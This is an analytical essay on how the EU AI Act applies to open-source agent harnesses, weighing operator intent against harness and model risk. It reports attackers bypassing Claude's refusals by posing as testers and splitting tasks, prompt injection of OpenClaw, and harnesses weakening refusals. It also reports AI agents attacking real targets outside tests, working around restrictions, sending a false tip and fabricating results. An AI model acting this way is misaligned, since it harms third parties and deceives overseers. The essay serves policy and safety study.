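# Regulating open-source agent harnesses whose risk depends on who runs them

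## What an agent harness is and how the law first meets it

An agent harness is the software around an AI model that lets the model take actions as well as write text. It runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and a memory, and carries out the actions the model requests. Many harness authors give their code away, so they have little idea who runs it. A security tester, an office worker and an extortionist can all download the same files. This makes harnesses hard to regulate under laws that sort products by their purpose, as the European Union's AI Act mostly does.

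The vocabulary is recent and still a bit loose. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026 and treats an agent as a model plus a harness. Engineers also say "scaffold". Some writers use that word for what the software assembles before a run and "harness" for what executes the run, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) drops the distinction because a running harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold. Its definition of the harness excludes the model's weights and training data, as well as whatever the agent is working on. For example, Anthropic's documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

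### One cycle of the loop

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or send an email. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, closes that gap. One cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The harness puts together a prompt. The prompt holds the user's goal, some standing instructions, a description of the computer, and a list of tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, what it does and what inputs it takes. The "shell" tool in Codex, for instance, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit.
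2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it. This is the step at which files change or messages go out.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can then request the next action.

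The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls first.

Codex sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. When the text grows too long for one model call, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. So apart from its training, the model's information about its situation comes from what the harness sends. If the prompt contains the sentence "the owner of this network has agreed to the test", the model has little to check it against.

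### The parts, and who supplies them

It helps to keep the model, the harness, the tools, the credentials and the operator apart, because they usually come from different people.

The model comes from an AI company, which either runs it on its own servers or lets people download it. Harnesses are often not tied to one model. Codex has a setting for the address to which it sends prompts, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness as able to work with any model behind a compatible interface. A harness's author therefore cannot know how capable the model will be or what it will refuse to do.

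Tools are the programs and services that the harness can call. Some come with the harness, and the operator adds others, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and data to AI models. A tool's maker writes one MCP "server" for it, and any harness that follows the standard can then use the tool. The harness author's precautions may not cover added tools. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the tool can reach, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers fall outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

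Credentials are the passwords, keys and login tokens that let a tool act on a particular account or machine. An email tool, for example, cannot read an inbox without credentials for it. A published harness normally contains no credentials for anyone's accounts, so much of what an agent can reach depends on which ones the operator supplies.

The operator is whoever runs the harness, chooses its model, and gives it goals and access. (The AI Act has its own, wider definition of "operator". The everyday sense is the one meant here.)

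Gertler and Floridi's team divide the harness itself more finely, into eight components, two of which are important for regulation. Sandboxing limits what the agent's code can reach. The permission model determines which actions within those limits run automatically, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. Either can fail while the other works. For example, an agent can wrongly delete a folder inside the sandbox without breaching it. In open code, both are defaults that an operator with some skill can change.

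A harness can also greatly affect how well a model performs, as results collected by Gertler and colleagues show. On CORE-Bench, a set of tasks about reproducing published research, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for them and 6.7% in AutoGPT, a general one. On a test of mobile programming, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the open-source OpenCode and 12% in Cursor, a commercial product, although that comparison did not hold computing effort equal. These models are old by now, but the size of the gaps is what matters here. The harness may also affect safety. OpenAI reported that its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside a test's scope can fall more than a hundredfold under its production harness and instructions, compared with its research set-up. That figure is preliminary, comes from the company's own evaluation, and does not separate the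 effect of the harness from that of the instructions. Still, it suggests that a harness author's choices have some effect on harm, at least while operators leave those choices in place.

### Public harnesses, licences and forks

Some public harnesses are general assistants. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes how OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, connects to messaging apps, email and calendars, and does chores such as answering routine messages or making reservations. The user has to choose a model for it. In March 2026 nearly a thousand people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops.

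Others are security harnesses, which developers publish for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. HexStrike AI, which the security researcher Muhammad Osama published in 2025, connects a model to more than 150 existing security programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. It is a borderline harness because it works as an MCP server and can leave another program to run the agent loop. Villager, which a Chinese group called Cyberspike released the same year, automates similar work. Cyberspike presented it as a tool for testing defences, but criminals have an obvious interest in both harnesses.

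Free and open-source licences let anyone use, study, change and redistribute the code. OpenClaw and HexStrike AI use the MIT licence, which permits nearly everything provided the copyright notice stays in place, and disclaims the author's liability. Adding a clause that forbids criminal use would do little to deter an extortionist, and the licence would no longer be open source. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition rules out licences that discriminate between people or between fields of use.

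The right to change and redistribute code also allows forks, which are independent copies of published code that others can change and release. Someone who dislikes an approval step can delete it and publish the rest under a new name, with new instructions and marketing. The original author can't block the fork, has no list of customers, and can't remove the copies by deleting the original. Commercial versions can follow within weeks. Gordon reports that by March 2026, China's biggest cloud companies had all adopted OpenClaw or a spin-off, and Tencent, MiniMax and Moonshot had released their own "Claw" products.

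### One harness, four operators

Four operators might download the same free harness on the same day. The harness can run commands, browse the web, read files and send messages.

A penetration tester under contract to a hospital gives an open-source agent harness the hospital's network addresses and asks it to find weaknesses. An extortionist gives the same harness the same kind of addresses and some stolen passwords, and asks it to copy patient files that he can threaten to publish. A company connects it to a folder of job applications and asks it to rank the candidates. A hobbyist connects it to her own email and calendar and asks it to organize her week.

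The author's conduct, publishing some files, was the same in all four cases. The tester and the extortionist may even see nearly identical tool calls at first, since both begin by scanning a network. They differ in whether the hospital gave the operator permission, which appears nowhere in the code.

### The AI Act as product-safety law

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, follows the model of the EU's rules for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Such rules set requirements that the maker must meet before a product goes on sale. The Act's requirements are stricter where the risk is higher, and the European Commission describes four tiers in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

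The Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (broadly, whoever puts the system on the market under its own name) have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, register the system and supply instructions. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list covering eight sensitive areas. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* gives recruitment and the granting of loans as examples of high-risk uses. Systems in the third tier have transparency duties. A chatbot, for instance, must tell people they are dealing with a machine. All other systems are subject only to a mild general duty to support staff in learning about AI. An estimate from the time of the original proposal put this last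 group at 85% of AI systems.

Alongside the tiers, the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A model becomes an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent running on another company's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, each with its own provider.

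A published harness does not fit neatly into the Act's definition of either a system or a model. It is a large bundle of those further components with no model inside. The Act defines an AI system as something that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and a harness in a code repository infers nothing. Read literally, the definition covers a harness only once someone connects a model, and when the code is free, that person is usually the operator. Official guidance does not settle the point. The European Commission states in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category, that the existing definitions of system and model are enough to cover them, and that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model. However, it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

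The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left this structure unchanged. It does contain the words "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes that certification bodies use when they apply for approval. The Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of both enforcement and the transparency duties. The amendment's main effect here is to delay the high-risk duties. Those for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Progress since then has been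 slow. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline from its research service, lists one harmonised standard for high-risk systems published by October 2026.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A popular open-source project may soon lose that exemption because its contributors rewrite parts of it every week.

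On a first reading, the Act classifies the four operators oddly. The company ranking applicants is the clear high-risk case because Annex III lists recruitment, and its duties begin in December 2027. The hobbyist is outside the Act. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Act does not affect private use. The penetration tester and the extortionist appear on no list of high-risk uses, although the extortionist plainly intends the most harm of the four. Criminal law applies to him, but the Act's tiers were built around sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, and do not list breaking into computers.

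For Nannini and colleagues, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on its internal design. They advise providers to begin with a full inventory of those actions and of the people affected. This is sound advice for a company selling a recruitment agent, but the author of a free harness cannot follow it, because users determine those facts on their own computers after publication and can change them from day to day. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from AAIF, the foundation that looks after MCP, gives the example of a document-summarising tool that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. The tool's classification may change without any change to its code.

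A lawmaker has to decide which fact about the code or its user should trigger a duty. It could be what the author wrote about the harness, what the code can do once a model is running in it, the access an operator grants, or how the harness is then used. The choice affects who has the duty and when it begins, and some of these options leave the author with no duty at all.

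## How much of the risk comes from the operator

Some of the risk has nothing to do with the operator, although the four operators suggest that the code is neutral and the risk depends entirely on who runs it. If the risk did depend entirely on the operator, there would be little point in regulating authors as well as operators. "Who runs it" also covers several different things, so this section splits the risk into five parts.

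| Part of the risk | What it covers | Who mostly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator intent | Whether the operator means to do harm | The operator |
| Operator competence | Whether the operator can plan a task, notice mistakes and recover from them | The operator, though a good model makes up for some of it |
| Harness design | How well the harness plans, what tools it has and what limits it sets by default | The author, until someone changes the code |
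| Model capability | What the model can do and what it refuses to do | The AI company that trains it, and the operator who picks it |
| Access granted | The accounts, machines and networks the agent can reach | The operator, who may have stolen the access |

Assigning a percentage of the risk to the operator, the model and the harness would mean little, because each depends on the others. An extortionist with an excellent harness gets nowhere if his model cannot find a way into the target's systems. Anthropic's analysis of accounts banned for malicious cyber activity uses a risk score that combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. It does not score the harness separately.

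### What attackers have done with published harnesses

HexStrike AI is the usual example of a harness that was published for defenders and then adopted by criminals. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reported that underground forum users were discussing how to use it against NetScaler, a Citrix network product, within hours of Citrix disclosing three serious flaws in it. One poster claimed to have succeeded. Others offered to sell lists of machines they had found with the tool.

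This is weak evidence that attacks took place. Check Point named no victim and described the machines on offer as "seemingly vulnerable". Its most quoted figure, that HexStrike cuts the time to exploit such a flaw from days to under ten minutes, came from the forum users. Attackers were already exploiting one of the three flaws when Citrix disclosed it, so later break-ins aren't evidence that HexStrike was used.

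Better evidence comes from the February 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which describes how APT31, a hacking group based in China, used Google's Gemini model to plan tests against specific American targets. The group's prompt began with words an honest tester could also have typed: "I'm a security researcher who is trialling out the hexstrike MCP tooling." Google disabled the accounts. The May 2026 issue of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that a suspected China-linked group deployed HexStrike and a second testing harness, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike kept a running record of the targets' exposed systems and moved between scanning tools without a person's help. Google does not report that either attack gained access.

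The case against Villager is weaker. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) reports 10,030 downloads in the two months after the tool's release, a figure that includes testers, criminals and people who were just curious. Regalado and Rousseau work for Straiker, which sells AI security products. They named no victim, and they called misuse a "realistic risk" mainly by analogy with Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing product that criminals adopted. They also took the tool's presence on VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, as confirmation of active use, but an upload shows only that somebody had a copy.

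The findings about Cyberspike itself are more worrying. An earlier Cyberspike product contained AsyncRAT, a well-known program for remotely controlling other people's computers, along with tools for recording keystrokes and hijacking webcams. Villager runs its attacks in temporary environments that wipe their logs after 24 hours, though penetration testers usually want those logs to show the client what happened. In this case the code gives some hint of its author's intentions, although it doesn't prove that Cyberspike meant to serve criminals.

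CyberStrikeAI, another open-source harness, has been linked to an actual crime. Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within six weeks. Team Cymru, which monitors internet traffic, reported in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that it found CyberStrikeAI running at one of the internet addresses Amazon published and saw that address communicating with a firewall of the targeted make. It is unclear how much the harness contributed, because Amazon's account is mostly about scripts that commercial AI models wrote for the criminals. Team Cymru also counted 21 addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February 2026, but running it isn't a crime, and some of those addresses could belong to testers.

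Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the closest match to the extortionist in the hospital example. A Russian-speaking criminal had stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought at least $1.5 million for it. He later ran an open-source penetration-testing platform against live web applications and left its exploitation features on, so its agents attacked the weaknesses they found.

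In several observed cases, not counting those known only from boasts or inference, attackers ran harnesses that defenders also use. These cases support the premise that a harness's risk depends on who runs it, as far as the operator's intent goes.

### A spying campaign with ordinary tools

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed account of an attack carried out largely by AI. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to attack and the choice of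 data to take.

The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked routine.

Anthropic found that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source testing software, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote little malware of its own. The group's custom work went into a harness, made up of servers that connected Claude to the tools and code that kept track of the campaign from one session to the next.

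This both supports and undermines the premise that a harness's risk depends on who runs it. The individual tools were harmful here only because of the operators' purpose, so banning them would have hit thousands of testers. But a well-resourced spying group evidently thought a good harness was worth building. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that public harnesses such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the same machinery. Later attackers can therefore skip much of that work, whatever the harnesses' developers intended.

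Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used and which sees only what passes through its own services. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, an awkward finding that the company had no obvious reason to publicise. Claude reported passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public. The operators had to check everything, which takes some skill.

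### Does the operator need to be good at it?

The firewall case shows fairly clearly what a mediocre attacker could do in early 2026. AWS rated the group's own technical ability as low to medium. The group broke into firewalls with exposed login pages and weak passwords, and in several victims' networks it went on to steal the full database of user credentials. It mostly failed against patched or well-configured systems. The operators could run the commands that AI wrote for them, but they couldn't fix an attack that went wrong or adapt when a network differed from the plan, so they moved on to easier victims.

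AI seems to have closed more of that gap since then. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a lone French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties and media. Claude helped the activist develop and debug an attack that used a previously undocumented flaw to take over at least four websites. The activist also took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Anthropic also found that criminals often did not understand the systems they were robbing and left the details to the AI. It concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what a typical amateur achieves, but they suggest that lack of skill now limits malicious operators less than it used to.

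### What the harness adds

In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) tested whether harness design adds anything in hacking by holding the model fixed and changing the harness. Their harness, HPTSA, divides the work among several agents that run on the same model. A planner explores a website and decides what to try. A manager then picks from six specialists, most of which have their own instructions, tools and background documents for one type of flaw, and passes on findings from earlier attempts. The rationale for dividing the work is that a single agent tends to get lost when it has to abandon one line of attack and start another.

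The team tested HPTSA on 14 real flaws in open-source web software, all published after the training cutoff of the model it used, a version of GPT-4. They rebuilt the vulnerable sites in a sandbox, gave the agents no description of the flaws, and checked the results by hand. HPTSA succeeded in 18% of single attempts and exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts. It beat the main baseline, a single GPT-4 agent, by a factor of 4.3 on single attempts and 2.0 within five. Neither MetaGPT, a general-purpose harness that also uses several agents, nor two conventional security scanners exploited any of the flaws.

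Zhu and colleagues then removed parts of the harness. Without the specialists, or without their documents, success per attempt roughly halved. When the harness called specialists at random, with no planner or manager, it fell to about a thirteenth. So much of the success depended on the harness's design. However, when the team ran the full harness with two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, neither exploited anything, so even a good harness doesn't help if the model is too weak.

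That test covered only fourteen flaws and used a version of GPT-4 that is now very old. Later studies find smaller gains from the harness. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) compares specialised hacking harnesses with plain coding agents on 104 penetration-testing tasks. With GPT-5, a specialised harness called MAPTA solved 76.9% of the tasks and the ordinary Codex harness solved 67.3%, although the two had different budgets. With a newer model, GPT-5.5, the same Codex harness solved 96 tasks, or 92%. Changing the model therefore added about 25 percentage points, compared with fewer than ten from the specialised harness. Two different prompts telling Codex to behave like a security expert made no difference.

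A harness can save money even where it adds little ability. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) cites CHECKMATE, which raised success by more than 20% and cut costs by more than half using the same model. An extortionist who attacks hundreds of firms at once would care about the cost savings at least as much as the higher success.

Research on coding and office work is less consistent. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared a fuller harness, SWE-agent, with a minimal one on software repairs. The fuller one added 9.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.1 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, probably because very weak models can't use a complicated harness and strong ones manage without it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models through three coding harnesses and, unlike earlier studies, also repeated runs with the same harness.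 Switching harnesses changed about as many results as repeating a run. One harness was an exception, trailing by 8 to 9 points on one model and leading by 14 on another. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office-type tasks in several languages, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92% in Claude Code and 70% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored nearly the same in every harness.

The harness adds capability, but how much depends on the model, and the gain in hacking seems to shrink as models improve. If a plain coding harness solves 92% of a penetration-testing benchmark, a rule that singles out "hacking harnesses" would miss a tool that does much the same job.

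Harness design can also affect whether the model refuses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested several harnesses on the same task and the same kind of machine that human professionals used. It reports refusals from Claude Code and MAPTA but none from its own harness, ARTEMIS, running the same underlying models, and attributes the difference to harness and prompt design. The finding is tentative because there were only two ARTEMIS trials. If it holds up, a harness author can weaken a model's safeguards without changing the model, and a downloader who doesn't know how to get around a refusal would benefit most.

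### Honest users, and attackers who never run the harness

A badly secured harness is dangerous even when its operator means well, and OpenClaw is the best-known example. Users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code that anyone can publish on a marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, VirusTotal's researchers reported security risks in these skills, and Google Threat Intelligence Group observed people distributing malicious packages disguised as skills. Hidden code in such a package runs on the user's computer. Since OpenClaw often has wide access to that computer, the code can download more malware or steal private files.

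Even an add-on written in good faith can cause harm if it is written carelessly, since it may leave passwords where other software can read them. Attackers can also use prompt injection, where they hide instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic lists prompt injection of OpenClaw installations among the methods of criminals who search the internet for easy victims. The hobbyist who connected her email and calendar is exposed to all of these risks, even though she has done nothing wrong and the attacker never runs her harness.

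Attackers can also target the third-party code a harness uses. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several popular open-source projects, including LiteLLM, a component that connects software to different companies' models. The group planted a program that stole login keys, and it made money from the keys through partnerships with extortion gangs. Operators could have installed the malicious version just by updating a component they trusted.

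The harness's author has some control over these risks. OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill published on ClawHub, and now approves the skill, attaches a warning or blocks it depending on the result. The scanner will miss some malicious skills, and users can install skills from elsewhere, but the scans still reduce the danger to people who had no part in the decision to add them.

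### Good intentions and expert operators

The incidents of 2026 are a more direct test of the premise that risk depends on the operator, because these operators were neither malicious nor incompetent. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with their cyber safeguards switched off and internet access left on. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

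In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no harm resulted. When the Institute replayed the scenario, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attack. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. So the attack was not simply a misunderstanding that a clearer instruction would have fixed.

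*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site's staff marked it as spam. Anthropic judged the overall impact of these actions minimal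 but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These operators did make mistakes. The Institute chose to turn the safeguards off and leave the internet on, and a more careful operator wouldn't have. This supports the premise only if it means that the risk depends on what operators do, especially how much access they give, rather than on whether they are good people. The risk also depends on the model. The Institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse outside a test than they did in the replay.

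These incidents involved expert organisations running their own tests and internal work, and none shows that an open-source harness was at fault. But a hobbyist with a free harness and a comparable model would have fewer people watching the logs.

### How much of the premise survives

In deliberate attacks, a good part of the risk comes from the operator. Testers and spies use the same files, and AWS warned defenders that finding the open-source tools from its firewall case on a network doesn't prove a break-in, because security professionals use them too. A regulator who looked only at the code could rarely tell which operators were dangerous. Villager's vanishing logs are the sort of exception that might justify a closer look at a tool's author.

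The risk does not depend entirely on the operator. Model capability can matter more than the harness, and the agent's access determines how far a mistake or an attack can spread. The harness's developer also affects the risk, in ways that vary by feature. Better planning and easier connections to tools help every operator, including extortionists, although the advantage seems to be shrinking as models improve. Safety features can instead restrict what operators do. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a small harness for penetration-testing research, points out that every action passes through the harness, so it is the natural place to record and block actions. OpenAI's preliminary figures for its production harness are consistent with this.

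But those features protect people only while the operator leaves them on, and the extortionist has good reason to remove them. The hobbyist will probably never open the settings, so the author's defaults are most of her protection. Safety duties on authors could therefore do a fair amount to protect honest operators and the people their agents deal with, but much less to stop criminals.

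## Intended purpose as the test of risk

The AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by what their providers write about them. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", along with the context and conditions of that use. The evidence for this purpose is the provider's instructions for use, promotional and sales material, statements and technical documentation. The July 2026 amendment did not change this definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

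Much of the material that defines an open-source harness's intended purpose is in its README, the text file that a code repository displays on its front page. The author's website, demo videos and posts may count too. An author can therefore change a harness's legal class by editing the README, without changing the code.

Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", so the same use can't be both intended and misuse. If an author publishes a harness for testing networks with their owners' permission, a tester with a hospital's permission is using it as intended and an extortionist is misusing it. That sort of misuse is easy to foresee now that attackers have run the HexStrike AI harness against real companies.

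As the Act is written, foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk under Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses. Once a system is classified as high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of normal use. Providers of systems outside the high-risk tier have no such duty, however predictable the misuse.

Product-safety law relies on the maker's stated purpose for practical reasons. The maker has to meet the requirements before the product goes on sale, so the classification can't depend on how people actually use it. A written purpose exists by then, the maker controls it, and an inspector can read it. It also gives testers a standard, since the Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Finally, it limits the maker's responsibility. A company that sells kitchen scales shouldn't have to meet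 the rules for medical equipment just because a nurse might weigh a drug on them.

This works well for products with a recognisable job. A general harness has no particular job until an operator gives it one.

### From purpose to Annex III

Article 6 offers two routes into the high-risk tier. One covers regulated products and their safety components, and applies only if the product needs a third-party check before sale. A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is safety or if its failure would endanger people or property. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The AI's purpose is to save energy, but a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire.

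A harness is more likely to be high-risk through the other route, Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of these uses. In Freshfields' reading, the official examples all involve AI that materially influences decisions about people's opportunities, services or rights.

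The company that ranks job applicants fits this description exactly. Having a manager review the ranking would not change the classification, because high-risk systems are already required to have human oversight. Dividing the work among several cooperating agents would not change it either, because such a system is assessed as a whole under the European Commission's draft guidance.

Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use can fall outside the high-risk tier if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. Law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) gives the examples of putting CV data into a standard structure, detecting duplicates and planning interviews. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on it must document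 its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, which is a lot of work for someone who publishes code in their spare time.

### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

An author who has never thought about recruitment could still end up with a high-risk system because of one paragraph in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission released the draft on 19 May, more than three months late.

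Paragraph 12 applies when a provider markets or documents a system as suitable for a wide range of contexts and tasks, without consistent limits or exclusions for high-risk uses. The Commission would then treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, and the system as high-risk. This holds "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

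A system stays high-risk if its terms of service exclude high-risk uses but its examples or general positioning promote them. Any limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. The consultation on them had closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance tools, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but national authorities will probably still use it as their starting point.

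Paragraph 12 may not fit the Act. Article 3(12) refers to the use "specified" in the provider's information, but paragraph 12 would add uses that the provider never specified, partly because they are foreseeable. Yet two paragraphs earlier the Commission keeps foreseeable misuse separate from intended purpose. The Commission could reply that "any task" includes ranking applicants, and that a provider who advertises a product for everything has specified everything. That seems right where the provider explicitly claims universal use, but it is much less convincing where the provider has merely failed to list exclusions.

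### Is every general harness high-risk?

Applied to a general-purpose harness, the argument has six steps:

1. The harness is an AI system.
2. Its author presents it as able to do almost anything.
3. The author's materials do not consistently exclude high-risk uses.
4. High-risk uses, such as ranking applicants, are feasible and foreseeable.
5. The harness's intended purpose therefore includes those uses.
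6. A system whose intended purpose includes an Annex III use is high-risk, unless an exception applies.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on what the author wrote. Step 4 is easy to accept for any harness that can read files, because today's models can rank a folder of CVs and people want them to. Step 6 closely follows the wording of the Act.

Step 1 is less certain. The Commission repeats in its draft that a system must meet the Act's definition of an AI system before it can be classed as high-risk, and a repository that contains no model may not meet it. The case that a harness qualifies is stronger if the author ships it with a ready-made connection to a model, and stronger again if the author also hosts a working version.

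Step 5 is the critical step, since it rests on paragraph 12 alone. Its breadth is one reason to doubt it. The same reasoning would make ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot high-risk unless their makers excluded hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and the other high-risk uses throughout their materials. A rule that covers most general assistants by default is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the high-risk category as "limited and proportionate".

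DLA Piper starts from an opposing reading, in which the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose by deciding what to use it for. A user who picks a high-risk use may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. On this view, a general harness has no high-risk purpose when its author publishes it, and a company that uses it to process job applications creates that purpose.

Article 3(12) counts against this reading because it refers to the use intended by the provider, and an ordinary user isn't the provider. Article 25 gives the reading some support. It covers people who change the purpose of a general-purpose AI system that "has not been classified as high-risk", which implies that some general-purpose systems start outside the high-risk tier. Paragraph 12 also allows for such systems, but only if their providers have carefully excluded high-risk uses.

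DLA Piper thinks the draft largely confirms that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the burden, but that paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems. A provider has to rebut that presumption with consistent exclusions, which the firm warns may be difficult. The firm does not claim that its reading settles the matter. The Commission probably has the stronger argument where an author advertises universal use, and DLA Piper where the author has said little.

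### Four READMEs for the same code

Suppose an author is considering four different READMEs for the same harness, which has a shell, a browser, and access to files and email. The table shows how much depends on the README's text, assuming that the harness counts as an AI system and that the author is its provider.

| README | Likely class under the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Install with one command and add your model key. Tools: shell, browser, files, email." | Unclear | The author makes no broad claim but sets no limits |
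| "An AI agent for any task. If you can describe it, it can do it." | High-risk | The author claims universal use and excludes nothing |
| "For penetration testing with the system owner's written permission. Not for any other use." | Not high-risk | The purpose is narrow, consistent and outside Annex III |
| "Not for hiring or any other high-risk use", beside a video of the agent ranking 200 CVs | High-risk | The video promotes an Annex III use |

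A harness whose README only lists its tools is the hardest to classify. The Commission wants providers to describe the intended use unambiguously, and this author has described none. An authority could argue that a shell, a browser and email together make a general-purpose product. It would probably also search the author's posts and documentation for a more explicit statement of purpose. If it found nothing, it would struggle to point to a use that the author had "specified", as Article 3(12) requires. That result would reward authors for saying as little as possible, which is bad for honest operators, who need to know what a harness is suitable for.

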